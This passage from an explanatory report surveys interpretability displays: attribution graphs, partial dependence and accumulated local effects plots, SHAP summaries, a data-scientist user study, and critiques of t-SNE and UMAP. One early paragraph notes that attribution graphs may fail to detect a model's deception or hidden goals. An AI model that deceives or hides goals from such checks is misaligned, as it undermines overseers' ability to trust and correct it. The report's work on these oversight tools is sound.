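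They also tested the arrows more systematically. They removed one feature at a time from the original model and compared the effect on other features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to programs that generate images. In similar tests on three of these programs, the median correlations were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.69. Correlations of this size make the graphs a reasonable guide to further experiments, but any particular arrow could easily be wrong.

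Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation of a network's mechanism is true or false regardless of who is asking, and experiments like the swap of Texas for California test whether the graphs are true in that sense. The graphs can still be hard to use, because even after software has removed the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues say that the raw graphs are not particularly useful without a good interactive display. When the method works, a trained person can understand the overall picture in one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that anyone can now view graphs for selected models on the website Neuronpedia, and proposes a way to automate some of the grouping and naming.

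A regulator who used these graphs to check a model for deception or hidden goals, and found nothing suspicious, would currently have only weak evidence that the model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important problems at present. But it did sometimes expose reasoning that was not clear from a model's answers, and they think such checks may become possible.

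## What can plots and maps of data show about a model?

Many models used by banks and hospitals take as input a row of a table, with columns such as income, age or blood pressure. There is no image to overlay with a heatmap, so developers plot the model's predictions against one column at a time. They also draw maps of whole datasets, in which each dot represents a person, an image or a biological cell. Most of these displays combine hundreds or thousands of cases, so they can show things about the whole model that a heatmap of one image cannot.

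### One curve for everybody

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To make one for age, software sets everyone's age in the dataset to 20, leaves the other columns alone, and averages the model's predictions. It does the same for 21, 22 and so on, then joins the averages with a line. For feature j and value v, with N cases:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(case i with feature j set to v)

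The averaging can hide a strong effect. Suppose a model predicts x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is the dose of a drug, measured from the usual dose, and x₂ is a gene coded as +1 for half of the patients and −1 for the rest. A higher dose raises the prediction for the first group and lowers it for the second.

| x₁ | Prediction if x₂ = −1 | Prediction if x₂ = +1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
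| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The partial dependence plot for x₁ is a flat line at 0, although changing x₁ changes the prediction for every patient.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws one line per case. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. In the drug example, half the lines rise and half fall, so the plot looks like an X.

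They found a similar pattern in a model that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, but some individual lines rose and others fell. When they coloured the lines by the number of rooms, they saw that predicted prices tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods with larger homes and fall in those with smaller ones.

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction would change if everyone had a given value of a feature. Using it to decide whether the feature matters at all is a mistake. Plotting a separate line for each person shows whether the model treats the feature the same way for everyone, but it cannot establish that real patients differ in the same way. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that crossing lines can also come from noise, limited data or a model that has fitted its training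 data too closely.

### Impossible patients

Both plots become unreliable when features are correlated, because the software creates combinations of values that rarely or never occur. In the heart data that *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) uses as an example, maximum heart rate during exercise tends to fall with age, but a plot for age would still pair an age of 75 with the heart rate of a 25-year-old. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy, which such methods would test on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

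The model returns a prediction for these cases too, but its training never tested whether such predictions are sensible. Suppose two blood tests, x₁ and x₂, always agree, and their results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across patients. Model A predicts x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)². For every real patient the second term is zero, so the prediction is x₁. But the partial dependence plot for x₁ also averages over made-up patients whose tests disagree, so it falls by about 2 and then rises by about 3. The individual lines curve in the same way, and each is realistic only where the two tests agree.

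Averaging the predictions for real patients who have each value of x₁ also misleads, as Apley (2016) explains in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. Suppose model B outputs x₂ as its prediction and ignores x₁. Patients with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, so the average prediction rises with x₁ anyway.

Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects plot. It divides the range of x₁ into short intervals. For the real patients in each interval, it computes how much the prediction changes when x₁ moves from one end of the interval to the other, and averages these changes. It then adds up the averages from left to right. The table shows how far each curve has moved from its starting point at x₁ = 0.

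| Plot for x₁ | Model A, at 0.5 and 1 | Model B, at 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | −2, +1 | 0, 0 |
| Average for real patients | +0.5, +1 | +0.5, +1 |
| Accumulated local effects | +0.5, +1 | 0, 0 |

Only accumulated local effects give a sensible result for both models. But they are averages too, so they would also show a flat line for the drug and the gene.

How much correlation between features matters depends on the model. Hooker and Mentch proved that a weighted sum gives the correct slopes no matter how correlated its features are, because it follows the same straight line everywhere. Flexible models are less predictable. In simulations with two strongly correlated features, the individual lines for neural networks differed considerably from the true relationship.

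They found a related fault in permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much worse the predictions get. For random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks, it ranked the two correlated features above three others that mattered just as much. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to restrict the invented cases, including a modified accumulated local effects plot.

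A simpler precaution is to mark each person's actual value on their line, as Goldstein and colleagues do. A reader can then put less weight on parts of the line far from the mark.

### Reading a SHAP summary plot

SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the features, can also describe many predictions at once. A SHAP summary plot has a row for each feature, usually with the most influential at the top, and each row has one dot per case. A dot's horizontal position shows the feature's SHAP value for that case, which is how far the feature moved the prediction above or below the average. Its colour shows the feature's own value, usually red for high and blue for low.

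The lender's model described earlier gives one point per €1,000 of income and subtracts 20 points for living in certain districts. If the average income is €40,000, an applicant who earns €50,000 has a reddish dot at +10 in the income row, and one who earns €30,000 has a bluish dot at −10. If a quarter of applicants live in the penalised districts, the average penalty is 5 points. Applicants from those districts therefore have dots at −15 in the district row, and everyone else has dots at +5, so living elsewhere counts as an advantage.

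For the drug and the gene, the summary plot is more informative than partial dependence. If x₁ averages 0 and is unrelated to x₂, each is credited with half of the prediction, x₁x₂/2. Patients with x₁ = 0.8 therefore appear as red dots at both +0.4 and −0.4. The spread shows that the dose matters, and the mixed colours suggest that its effect depends on something else, but the plot doesn't show that this is the gene.

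*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared how well a model's predictions can be reconstructed from different explanations. No method beat partial dependence when the features were independent, but SHAP did better when the features were correlated, as they nearly always are in real tabular data.

A summary plot is good for showing which features move a model's predictions most, and in which direction. It is often wrongly used to infer what would happen to people if a feature changed. It can't show that, because SHAP values are calculated only from the model and its data. If a hospital's model uses age to correct a blood pressure reading, age will have large SHAP values even if it has no connection with the disease. Likewise, the lender's plot shows that a higher income raises the model's predicted chance of repayment, but not whether a pay rise would make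 anyone more likely to repay.

### What data scientists saw in the plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use such displays to find faults. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a 1994 US census dataset and a task based on it. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

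Kaur and colleagues had eleven data scientists at a large technology company explore the data and a model with one of two tools. Five used SHAP plots, and six used a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve for each feature, so a plot of the curves shows the model itself. Everyone received a tutorial. The researchers counted a problem as noticed if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more tests.

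| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model used today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For a tenth of high earners, age had been replaced by 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| The same information about education appeared in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
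| One kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants hardly needed to read a plot to find the two problems that most of them noticed. They still rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The replaced ages made predicted income jump at 38. The plot accurately showed that the model had learned to associate that age with high earnings, but the association came from a data-processing error. One participant accepted it anyway, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Other participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, or compared features across plots without noticing that the scales differed.

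Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated it just as ready for use. Across all groups, only 18.3 per cent rated the model's readiness low, and 14.2 per cent were neutral.

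Only 5.6 per cent of people could accurately describe the score axis on plots of single predictions, and only 1.9 per cent on plots of the whole model. About half did not understand the axes at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. Many also expected the tools to do more than they could, such as automatically check for social bias. Some invented reasons for what they saw. One person who used SHAP thought the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit assets.

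People read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots. This may be a reason to prefer models whose plots show the whole calculation, although the two tools explained different models. More experienced people tended to be more cautious about using the model. The study had no group without plots, so it does not show whether the plots made anyone's judgement worse, but it does show that having a suitable plot is not enough, even for the people most likely to use one.

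### Flattening a thousand dimensions

Developers may also want to see how a network represents a whole dataset. One layer of a network might turn each chest X-ray into 1,000 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Two popular methods, t-SNE (introduced in 2008) and UMAP (2018), arrange such points on a flat map. If the X-rays form separate groups and each group comes from a different hospital, the network has picked up differences between the hospitals. The map cannot show whether the pneumonia score depends on those differences, so developers still have to test that.

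To make its map, t-SNE first calculates how likely each point j is to be a neighbour of point i, given the distance dᵢⱼ between them:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

It then moves the points on the map until their nearness to one another matches these values as well as possible. The scale σᵢ is larger where points are sparse, and depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the map so that it has similar links. Both methods are therefore designed to keep neighbours together, not to keep all distances in proportion.

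Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, made maps of artificial data to show what a reader should not infer.

- **The size of a cluster.** They made one cluster ten times as spread out as another, but the two looked about the same size on the map. The scale σ adapts to each region, which expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones.
- **The distance between clusters.** They placed three clusters so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, one perplexity setting showed this well. With 200 points per cluster, none of the settings they tried did.
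- **The existence of clusters.** At a low perplexity, 500 random points formed what looked like distinct groups.

Trying several settings and repeating the calculation can expose some of these errors. But *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that some maps stay extremely stable while fitting noise, so a pattern that appears every time may still be false. It also describes criticism of a large US genome study that used UMAP to map volunteers' genomes and coloured the dots by self-reported race. The method produced the sharply separated groups, but the map included no warning about this.

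*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with almost no separation. Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies each term in t-SNE's similarity formula by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. Suppose points are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 3 units apart between clusters. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters are now barely distinguishable by distance, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same map.

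This may sometimes be an advantage, because random noise in many measurements adds a similar amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE can filter it out. But the reader cannot tell from the map how strong the separation was in the data. Bergam and colleagues also showed that adding a single well-chosen point can destroy the clusters on a map, and that t-SNE often places extreme outliers inside a cluster.

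### The elephant and the reply

These maps are disputed in biology, where researchers use them to compare individual cells by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. By their measure of overlap, a typical cell kept fewer than about 14 of its original neighbours. They also wrote a program that could arrange cells in any shape, including an elephant. The elephant map preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Chari and Pachter concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring biological data.

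Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that it measured only distances. They tried to identify a cell's type from its neighbours on the map, which worked more than 90 per cent of the time with t-SNE and UMAP but less than 62 per cent with the elephant. A cell's neighbours on the map were mostly different from those in the original data, as Chari and Pachter had found, but the new ones tended to be of the same type as the cell. The cell types came from earlier computer analyses of the same data, which could have biased the test, but simulated cells with known types gave the same result.

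Lause and colleagues make the stronger case on whether the maps are arbitrary. Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should base further calculations on them. They disagree about using them for exploration, which Lause and colleagues support as long as researchers check any finding in the original data. On this evidence, t-SNE and UMAP are useful for exploring which cases resemble each other and might form a group, but people often wrongly use them to judge how different the groups are.

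### Why the misuse continues

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis that used maps of this kind. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31. Researchers often used them to compare the density of clusters or the distances between them, and 44 per cent of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern continued after well-known guides to both methods were published.

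For questions about distance, Jeon and colleagues recommend older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. PCA often shows clusters less clearly, and researchers misused it in about half of the papers too. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used simple projections like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. They frequently used maps to confirm what they already believed, as well as to explore the data.

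The tool in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* makes the distortion visible, but researchers also need a reason to check for it. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly make such maps. Five found it hard to choose a final version because the results varied so much with the settings. Three said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method.
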